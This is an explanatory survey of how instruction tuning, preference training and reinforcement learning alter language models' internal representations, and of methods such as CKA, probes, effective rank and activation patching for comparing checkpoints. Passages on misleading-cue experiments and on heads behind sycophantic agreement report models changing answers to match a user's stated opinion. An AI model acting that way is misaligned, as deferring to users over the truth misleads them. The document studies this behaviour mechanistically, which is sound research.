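# How instruction tuning and alignment training change a language model's internal representations

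## What training after pretraining changes, and what "shared" and "local" mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that define it, so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next. This produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers usually save the weights at several points during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint.

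Post-training visibly changes a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares two models' responses to the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, correctly continued with George W. Bush but then drifted into the governor of Florida, gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, also named Bush and gave the dates of his two terms. It is harder to establish what changed inside the network, and most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights), which researchers can download and examine at modest cost. The leading commercial models are larger and go through far more post-training, so findings from the small models may not hold for them.

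### Layers and activations

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers each. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For example, one head might carry a person's name from the start of a sentence to a pronoun near the end. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of thousands of simple units called neurons, then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum from the first layer to the last. A final matrix converts that sum into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

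An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Activations depend on the input text, while weights stay fixed after training. Some properties, such as whether a statement is true, vary along a single line, called a direction, in the space of activations. A code, or representation, is any pattern in the activations that stands for something.

If post-training makes an early layer add slightly more to the running sum along a direction that later layers already respond to, the output can change a great deal even though the later layers' weights stay the same. Researchers describe such arrangements as circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of connected components, mostly heads and MLPs whose outputs feed one another, that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Post-training might leave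 a circuit unchanged, strengthen it, give it new inputs or build another one.

### What each stage of training rewards

After pretraining, models usually go through instruction tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe of this kind in *Tülu 3*, along with the checkpoint after each stage, which makes it easier to study what each stage changed.

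Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers put both into a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark which turn belongs to the user and which to the assistant. Training then raises the probability of the response. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

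$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\text{average}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where x is an instruction, y the response paired with it and θ the weights, and the average runs over all the training examples. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into one term per token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the pressure falls mainly on tokens that the model would not have produced. This is the pretraining objective again on much narrower data, usually with no loss on the instruction itself. It contains examples to imitate and no examples to avoid.

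Preference training supplies those. Its data are judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Older methods fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the reward model and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\text{average}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

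Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is a frozen reference, normally the SFT checkpoint, so g(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability under the reference. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss compares how much more likely each response has become since training began, and is lower when the preferred one has gained more.

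At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response doubles in probability while the other halves, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is largest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

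In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to problems such as mathematics exercises, and a program checks them. The model receives a fixed reward for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. It is not shown how to reason through the problems. Training makes whatever steps tended to precede correct answers more probable, including steps that no person would have written.

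Tülu 3 used 939,344 prompts for SFT, 354,192 preference pairs for DPO and, by Lambert's account, only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The scores of the 8-billion-parameter model, as Lambert and colleagues report them, did not move together:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
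| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat responses) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The order is a convention, and recent recipes depart from it. Lambert describes four stages for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model: supervised tuning on worked reasoning examples, large-scale reinforcement learning, more supervised tuning on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning. Several developers now train specialist models and distil them into one. "The SFT checkpoint" therefore means different things in different model families, and a result about one stage of Tülu 3 may not apply to the stage of the same name elsewhere.

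### Three meanings of "local"

A claim that post-training makes a model's codes more "local" can refer to any of three properties, which vary independently. The codes may be task-specific, so that each serves one task or a narrow group of tasks, whereas a shared code serves many. Each code may be concentrated in a few neurons, heads or layers rather than distributed over a large part of the network. Or the codes may exist in only one checkpoint rather than being shared between checkpoints.

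Suppose a company tunes a 7-billion-parameter base model into an office assistant. After tuning, two attention heads in layer 15 encode whether the user wants a short answer. The base model has no similar representation. The assistant uses this one when it summarizes reports, drafts emails and explains recipes, so it is shared across tasks. The assistant also has a representation of legal chess moves, which it uses only for chess. This one is spread across thousands of neurons in twenty layers, and the base model already had it. A researcher could call either representation local, the first because it is confined to two attention heads and the second because it is used for only one task.

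Each property needs a different experiment. To learn whether a code is task-specific, a researcher disables it and measures on which tasks performance drops. To measure concentration, she counts how many components she has to alter before the behaviour changes. A common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. To learn whether two checkpoints share the code, she repeats the test in the base model. Summary scores for whole layers give only indirect evidence about these properties. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations use, but neither identifies what a code does.

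Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran all three kinds of test on a real behaviour. They asked multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", and used four types of cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they reset eight attention heads to their values without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, compared with at most 8% for eight heads picked at random. They also traced these heads' role back to the base models. Within this family of tasks, then, the code is shared across cue types, concentrated in a few heads, and shared between checkpoints. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads, so concentration found in one model may not hold in others.

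The comparison between checkpoints also depends on the starting checkpoint. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) finds that several training methods teach a model to rely on evidence in its prompt by reusing a direction already present in the starting checkpoint. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or instruction tuning created the direction, because the starting checkpoint had already been instruction-tuned.

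### Elicitation or new machinery

There are two competing views of what post-training does. In the elicitation view, the base model already has nearly everything it needs, and post-training gets it to use the useful part reliably. Most codes should then be shared between the base and tuned checkpoints, with changes in their strength or in what activates them. In the construction view, post-training builds circuits and features (interpretable properties that the model represents) that the base model lacked, so the tuned model should contain codes with no counterpart in the base model.

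Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of the elicitation picture, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. It holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, with no preference data. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The model also beat the same base model tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

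Hewitt and colleagues went further in 2024 with response tuning. They used the LIMA data but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the model saw only good responses. Llama-2-7B tuned this way won 43.3% of comparisons against the same model with full instruction tuning, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result matters because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta could rule that out for Llama 2.

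Their explanation is that the base model already links instructions to suitable responses but gives all such responses too little probability to produce them. They tested this by measuring how often a model gave the true response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%, so tuning did not strengthen the link on this measure.

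Other work provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a prompt with a few examples can get strong assistant behaviour out of a base model without further training. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, deleted, shuffled or misspelled words in the instructions used for tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after tuning on damaged instructions only, and 65.8 after tuning on clean ones. But the untuned base model also scored 65.8, so these scores provide little evidence about which part of the tuning data matters.

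Lambert accepts a version of elicitation but rejects the word "superficial". He thinks a few thousand examples can change style and raise scores on a narrow group of chat evaluations, but that it is a mistake to treat this as all of post-training, as the hypothesis does. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many other reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, and that share has been rising since. He expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light post-training. If he is right, research on small open models with light post-training will tend to support elicitation even if it is wrong for frontier models.

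Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. Such a program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples, or an adapter (a small trained module added to the frozen model). On GSM8K, the best program they found for a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B reached 1.1%. The best one for the pretrained model reached 67.6% and was about five million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits brought almost no further gain. Post-training had shortened the program needed to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible.

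That is elicitation in a precise sense, with two reservations. The post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which could account for part of the reduction in program length. Post-training also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program needed to reach a given score. Some of that increase may exist only because nobody has found the best programs for the pretrained model, since the method can show that a short program exists but can't rule out a better one.

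### Why behaviour cannot decide between them

All of this evidence concerns outputs. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why even a dramatic gain in outputs can come from elicitation. Suppose training maximizes a reward R while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model's distribution p₀. The best possible result is then

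$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response keeps its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward. Take a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β at 0.1. The factor is about 22,000, and the success rate goes from 0.1% to roughly 96%. On an ordinary benchmark this would look like a new ability. If the base model had succeeded once in a billion attempts, the same training would leave the rate near zero.

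Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can practically reach within a limited number of samples. They count a gain as creation only when training extends that range, for instance through search or new information, whether the method is SFT or RL. Their test is useful, and sampling the base model many times is an obvious control. But the test classifies behaviours and doesn't identify the circuits behind them. A network could make a rare answer common by strengthening the heads that already produced it or by developing a different circuit for the same answer, and the output probabilities would be identical in both cases.

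A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its activations for a given text. Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B unchanged and adjusted only its output probabilities, using three hand-written rules that favour ending the response as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 particular words. These rules raised its win rate against the instruction-tuned model from 2.4% to 24.4%.

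Conversely, a base model's failure doesn't show that the machinery is missing. When Gupta and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of four models in chat format, tuning seemed to make the models more prone to follow misleading cues. In plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format to begin with, so there were few correct answers for a misleading cue to change.

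Some cases fit neither picture well, and measurements inside both checkpoints can detect them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the heads behind a model's tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated. The base model already has the mechanism, and tuning hardly changes the heads that retrieve the answer. The heads that carry the stated opinion become stronger. The ten strongest after tuning have an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. This selection favours heads that happened to grow, but early heads in general also became stronger, with a slope of 1.33 between the two checkpoints. Testing only the models' answers could not distinguish this amplification from a new mechanism created by tuning.

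## How the insides of two checkpoints are compared

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher feeds the same texts to both, picks a layer, and stores one activation vector per text. This gives one table per checkpoint, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. With 1,000 texts, Llama 3.1 8B yields 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Many studies use the vector at the last token because tokens in these models receive information only from earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole text. However, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that last-token results were unstable in some models, while results from averaging over all tokens were stable across models.

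### CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought centered kernel alignment (CKA) into the study of neural networks, and Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, applied it to base and tuned language models. The calculation begins by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Next comes the dot product of every pair of activations within one checkpoint, which gives a square table of similarities between texts. The last step treats the two similarity tables as long vectors and takes the cosine between them. In the linear version, which most studies use, this works out as

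$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where X and Y are the two centred tables of activations and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means the same arrangement up to overall size, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The score depends only on the dot products between the texts' activations. Rotating all of one checkpoint's activations, reordering the coordinates or multiplying everything by a constant therefore leaves it the same, but stretching some coordinates more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to such stretching. They proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change gives the same value for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are texts, which would make it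 useless with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates.

The directions with the most variance dominate the CKA score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions barely changed CKA, even when it made the activations much less useful to a classifier. Post-training could therefore change important information in low-variance directions without much effect on the score.

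### Matched directions and probes

Two other methods look for one chosen property. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied both of them to truth. They gave each checkpoint simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, each after four labelled examples. They stored the activation at the last token of the prompt, in a layer that earlier tests had singled out, and computed

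$$t = \text{mean activation for true statements} - \text{mean activation for false statements}$$

This difference is the checkpoint's truth direction. Repeating the calculation in the other checkpoint gives a second direction. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance, even though the two directions still have little in common. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which raises the cosine expected by chance. Directions computed from randomly shuffled labels are therefore a better baseline than random directions.

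A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Du and colleagues used the truth direction t as the probe, taking its dot product with an activation and counting a positive result as "true". To test transfer, they built the probe on the base model's activations and applied it unchanged to the tuned model's. They compared its accuracy with that of a probe built on the tuned model, because without this control a poor result could mean either that the truth direction had changed or that the tuned model had none. For statements about cities, the base model's probe classified 95.9% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations correctly, compared with 94.7% for the tuned model's own probe. Both probes were built from five other datasets.

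Successful transfer of a probe shows that the same line separates true statements from false ones in both checkpoints, but not that either model uses that line to produce answers. A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with truth in the test statements, such as how often a city and a country appear together in text.

### Effective rank

The version of effective rank called RankMe starts from the principal axes of the table of activations: perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If p_i is the share of the total variance along axis i, then, as Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, define it,

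$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If two axes each account for half the variance, the sum in brackets is 0.693 and RankMe is 2. If one axis accounts for 90% of the variance and the other for 10%, the sum is 0.325 and RankMe is about 1.4, because the second axis contributes little.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) designed the measure for image models and used a slightly different formula. It calculates the shares from the table's singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the second example this gives 1.75 instead of 1.4, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The measure can't exceed the number of texts. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for an accurate estimate, and they advise using it only to compare runs of one training method. In their experiments a high rank was necessary for good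 performance but didn't guarantee it. The measure also doesn't show which dimensions a model uses, so two checkpoints could both score 200 while using entirely different ones.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the researcher has four statements. The true ones lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The truth direction is then (4, 0), and the probe classifies a statement as true if its first coordinate is positive.

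Now rotate every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The true statements move to (−1, 2) and (1, 2), the false ones to (−1, −2) and (1, −2). No dot product between statements has changed, so CKA is exactly 1. But the truth direction is now (0, 4), and its cosine with the old one is 0. The old probe still goes by the first coordinate, and gets two of the four statements right, which is what guessing would achieve. Other changes to the same four points affect the measures differently:

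| Change to every activation | CKA | Cosine of old and new truth directions | Accuracy of old probe | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.65 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.65 |
| Add 5 to the first coordinate | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.65 |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 10 | 0.28 | 1 | 100% | 1.18 |

Adding 5 to the first coordinate makes it positive for every input, so the old probe labels every input true. The direction that encodes truth is intact, and subtracting the new mean would repair the probe. CKA does not detect this shift. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 lowers CKA to 0.28, even though that coordinate is unrelated to truth. A study that reported only CKA therefore could not show whether the encoding of truth had changed.

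### Why descendants of one base model share coordinates

Two models trained separately normally differ by a rotation like the one in the example. Both start from random weights. Kornblith and colleagues point out that, for simple networks, if the random distribution favours no direction, training is equally likely to reach a given solution or a rotated copy of it. Coordinate 7 of one model therefore need not correspond to coordinate 7 of the other, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls this lack of correspondence a key difficulty in studying hidden representations. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it is possible to compute a cosine between their truth directions, but the result doesn't show whether the two models represent truth similarly.

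Post-training starts from the base model's weights, in which each layer already writes to some directions and reads from others. To move a representation to a new direction, training would have to change all the matrices that write or use it together, and a partial move would make the model worse. The original directions therefore tend to survive. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by inserting the outputs of tuned models' attention heads into the base model, Llama-7B. The base model could use these outputs, and its accuracy rose. Prakash and colleagues note that the tuned models could have ended up with quite different directions or scales. Their models had 7 billion parameters and fairly light tuning, so compatibility after months of reinforcement learning still needs to be tested.

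Cosines, transferred probes and neuron-by-neuron comparisons require either a common ancestor or a learned map between the two models' coordinates. CKA, RankMe and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models, require neither. But a high CKA doesn't make two representations interchangeable. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), most rotations of a layer's activations leave CKA unchanged but ruin the network's performance, because the later layers were trained on the original orientation.

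### How far CKA can be trusted

CKA can be very high for unrelated data. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed it for two unrelated tables of random numbers with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got 0.976. This happens because long random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so nearly all the weight in each similarity table lies on the diagonal, which holds every text's similarity to itself. The two diagonals look alike whatever the data. The usual remedy, a debiased version that sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the rest of the formula, lowered the score to 0.001. Debiased scores run from −1 to 1 (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

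Debiasing doesn't completely remove the bias in CKA. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a related measure that does have one, the squared distance between the two similarity tables. The estimator's error shrinks as the number of inputs and sampled neurons grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. They don't present this measure as a general replacement for CKA, and it has drawbacks for comparing checkpoints. It isn't normalized, so it would change if tuning merely made all activations larger. And when the two representations are almost identical, as they may be after light tuning, the standard way to estimate its error, resampling the data, becomes unreliable. Using more inputs helps with either measure. In vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational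 similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA settled at about 10,000 images, far more than the few hundred texts that some language-model studies use.

CKA has other faults that even unlimited data would not fix. Davari and colleagues took a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and shifted some of them in a direction that did not affect how a linear classifier sorted them. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly to almost 0, although the same linear classifier sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting a single picture's activations far enough had a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations also lowers the score. So does copying features different numbers of times. If one network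 stores a first feature in ten copies and a second feature once, and another network does the reverse, both hold the same information. But a formula in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) puts their CKA at 2M/(M² + 1) for M copies, which is about 0.2 for ten.

Davari and colleagues could also train a network towards almost any pattern of CKA scores between its layers. When the target patterns were shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes language models that were trained to have low CKA with each other but still made very similar predictions.

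These are mostly artificial cases, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA itself, since some of the problematic changes may be rare in practice. Tang and colleagues found a more worrying result in ordinary models. They used debiased CKA to compare the base and instruct versions of seven models, with 200 questions and the last token at layer 18. Base and instruct versions of the same model scored 0.80 on average, but models not derived from each other still averaged 0.65. The ranges also overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruct version (0.674). Those two base models come from the same developer and probably share training data, but the average across all pairs not derived from each other is high too. A score of 0.8 is therefore not enough to show that tuning left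 a layer largely unchanged.

CKA is best treated as a relative measure. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* uses it to compare layers with each other, keeps sample sizes equal, and adds a second similarity measure, baselines and probes. Davari and colleagues likewise recommend using several measures and stating which notion of similarity each one captures.

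### Activation patching and causal evidence

CKA, cosines, probes and RankMe are descriptive methods that researchers apply to activations without altering anything. In a causal test, researchers change something inside the model and record what happens to the output. Descriptive results can suggest such tests. For example, after finding the truth directions, Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations and checked whether its answers flipped between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

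The most common causal method is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the stored value, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the difference between the two prompts. The method misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any that encode that the answer is a place, because patching them has no effect.

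Copying activations from one run into another tests different things depending on which run supplies them. If they come from a prompt that produces a behaviour and go into one that doesn't, the experiment tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. If a behaviour requires two heads together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, so a sufficiency test misses both, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough on its own, a sufficiency test finds both and a necessity test misses them. Gupta and colleagues tested sufficiency when they reset eight heads to their values without the misleading cue. Tests of necessity can also understate a head's role because models have backup heads that become active when the main ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite,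 the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used, and they depend on technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing the way of corrupting the prompt or scoring the output could lead to a different interpretation. It also reports tentative evidence that some corruptions put a model into states it would not normally enter.

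Patching between models keeps the prompt fixed and takes the activation from another model. Prakash and colleagues introduced this method, calling it cross-model activation patching. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and then ask what is in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66% correctly, and two versions tuned on arithmetic each answered 82%. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a tuned model into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to the tuned model's. This locates where in the model the improvement arises, which neither CKA nor a probe could do.

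The method also helps when no suitable second prompt exists. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied a model trained on contradictory biographies of the same invented people. Any prompt about one of these people could bring up both versions, so the study copied activations from a second model, trained from the same base model on biographies without contradictions.

A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one. Du and colleagues found that activations for factual statements almost always worked when copied from the base model into the tuned one, but often failed in the opposite direction. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. A failed patch could also mean that the information was present in a form the receiving model's later layers could not use. Successful patches can also mislead if they replace too much. Replacing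 the whole activation at the last token of a late layer mostly transfers an answer the source model has already worked out, regardless of which earlier components produced it.

### The noise floor

Two runs of the same training end with different weights because, for instance, the order of the examples differs or the training procedure randomly switches off different units. The difference between such runs is called the noise floor, and a change between checkpoints is evidence about a training method only if it exceeds that floor.

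Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, show how much two models can differ because of the random seed alone. They continued training a French model with 150 million parameters on medical text. One version learned to fill in masked words throughout, while the other spent most of its training predicting the next word and then returned to masked words. Two masked-word runs with the same data in the same order, but different random seeds, differed by 49.7%, measured as 1 minus CKA. The difference between the two training methods was 56.5%, only 6.8 percentage points more.

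Comparing the checkpoints layer by layer is more informative. In layers 0 to 7, changing the training method moved the representations more than nine times as far as changing the seed did, so most of the noise must lie in later layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie then tested the training causally by freezing some layers' weights during next-word training. The method's 2.8-point advantage on medical tasks disappeared when they froze layers 0 to 7 but remained when they froze layers 8 to 14. Patching could not have shown this, because it tests what activations do in a finished model, not which weight changes the improvement depended on.

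These were small models, trained on 10 billion tokens, and the floor for a brief round of instruction tuning may be much lower. The floor is unknown for most published pairs of base and instruct models because developers usually release only one final run. A researcher can estimate it by tuning the same base model on open data with several seeds and comparing those runs using the same measure. The floor applies to cosines, probe accuracies and patching effects as much as to CKA. For example, if two seeds give truth directions with a cosine of 0.9, a cosine of 0.9 between the base and tuned models' directions is no evidence that the tuning method moved the direction.

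## How prompts and chat formats distort the comparison

A comparison of two checkpoints also depends on the input text. Researchers often give the tuned model prompts in its chat template and the base model plain text, because that is how people normally use each model. The two runs then differ in both weights and input, so either could cause a difference in activations.

### What a chat template adds

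Qwen's *Key Concepts* documents a chat template in which each turn consists of an opening special token, the speaker's role (such as "user" or "assistant"), a line break, the message, and a closing special token. To get a response, the software adds the opening of an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

The question "What is the capital of France?" is about seven tokens long, and the chat format adds three tokens before it and about five after it. Many studies use the activation at the last token, which is the question mark in plain text but, in chat format, is the line break after the word "assistant" for every question. Even a single model would therefore have different activations at the last token in the two formats.

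The template also moves every word of the question to a later position. This matters most for the first position, where activations are often much larger than elsewhere. For this reason, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which trained a crosscoder on the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, left out the beginning-of-text token. Qwen models have no such token, so the first position holds the word "What" in plain text and a template token in chat format. An average over all tokens could differ between the formats largely because of that one position.

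When the user hasn't written a system message, some templates also insert a default one that describes the assistant or gives it general instructions. Qwen dropped the default message with Qwen3, so templates from two Qwen generations can turn the same question into different input text. Templates can differ even within one training pipeline. According to Gupta and colleagues, the template for the DPO checkpoint of OLMo-2-32B adds a beginning-of-text token that the template for the next checkpoint lacks.

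### Base models that can't read the template

Many base models can't process the chat template, so putting both models' prompts in it doesn't always fix the comparison. A language model has a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, but pretraining gives that vector a useful value only if the token occurs in the training text. According to PyTorch's documentation, the template's special tokens are untrained in the base version of Llama 3. Qwen also says that its Qwen3 base models "do not know" the template.

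In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied how small models answer questions such as "what fascinates you?" They report that Qwen3-1.7B-Base can't parse the chat template's special tokens, so they had to give the base model plain prompts and the tuned model chat prompts. Certain words from the philosophy of mind appeared in 25% to 34% of the tuned model's answers and in fewer than about 9% of the base model's. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format.

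The problem varies between releases. According to the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, pretraining included the chat template's special tokens so that users could train small adapters in chat format without also retraining the token vectors. Researchers therefore need to test each base model, for example by checking whether it can answer easy questions in the template.

### The two-by-two design

To separate the effect of the weights from that of the format, a researcher can run both checkpoints in both formats. Suppose she measures how far activations extend along some direction, such as one for the user's wish for a short answer. These numbers are invented:

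| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tuned model | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The usual comparison, between the base model on plain text and the tuned model in chat format, gives a gap of 1.2. With all four readings, she can split it into three parts:

$$1.4-0.2=\underbrace{(0.5-0.2)}_{\text{weights: }0.3}+\underbrace{(0.3-0.2)}_{\text{format: }0.1}+\underbrace{(1.4-0.5)-(0.3-0.2)}_{\text{interaction: }0.8}$$

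The weights part is the effect of tuning when both models receive plain text. The format part is the effect of the template on the base model. The interaction is how much more the template raises the reading in the tuned model than in the base model. Here the interaction makes up two thirds of the gap, and someone making the usual comparison would attribute all of it to tuning alone.

The effect of tuning is 0.3 in plain text and 1.1 in chat format, so two studies of the same pair of models could report very different figures and both be correct. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, so it is 0.8 regardless of which one a study reports as the effect of tuning.

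The same subtraction works on whole activations, one coordinate at a time, if the tuned model was trained from the base model and so has largely kept its coordinates. CKA has no value for a single cell, so it has to be computed between pairs of cells. Comparing the two formats within one checkpoint shows the effect of the template, and comparing the checkpoints within one format shows the effect of tuning.

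A template might also add nearly the same vector to every prompt's activation. As in the earlier worked example, such a shift leaves CKA unchanged but can make a probe fail. So when a probe built on the base model's plain-text activations fails on the tuned model's chat activations, the template alone may be the cause, unless the researcher first subtracted each cell's mean.

### The design applied to a real behaviour

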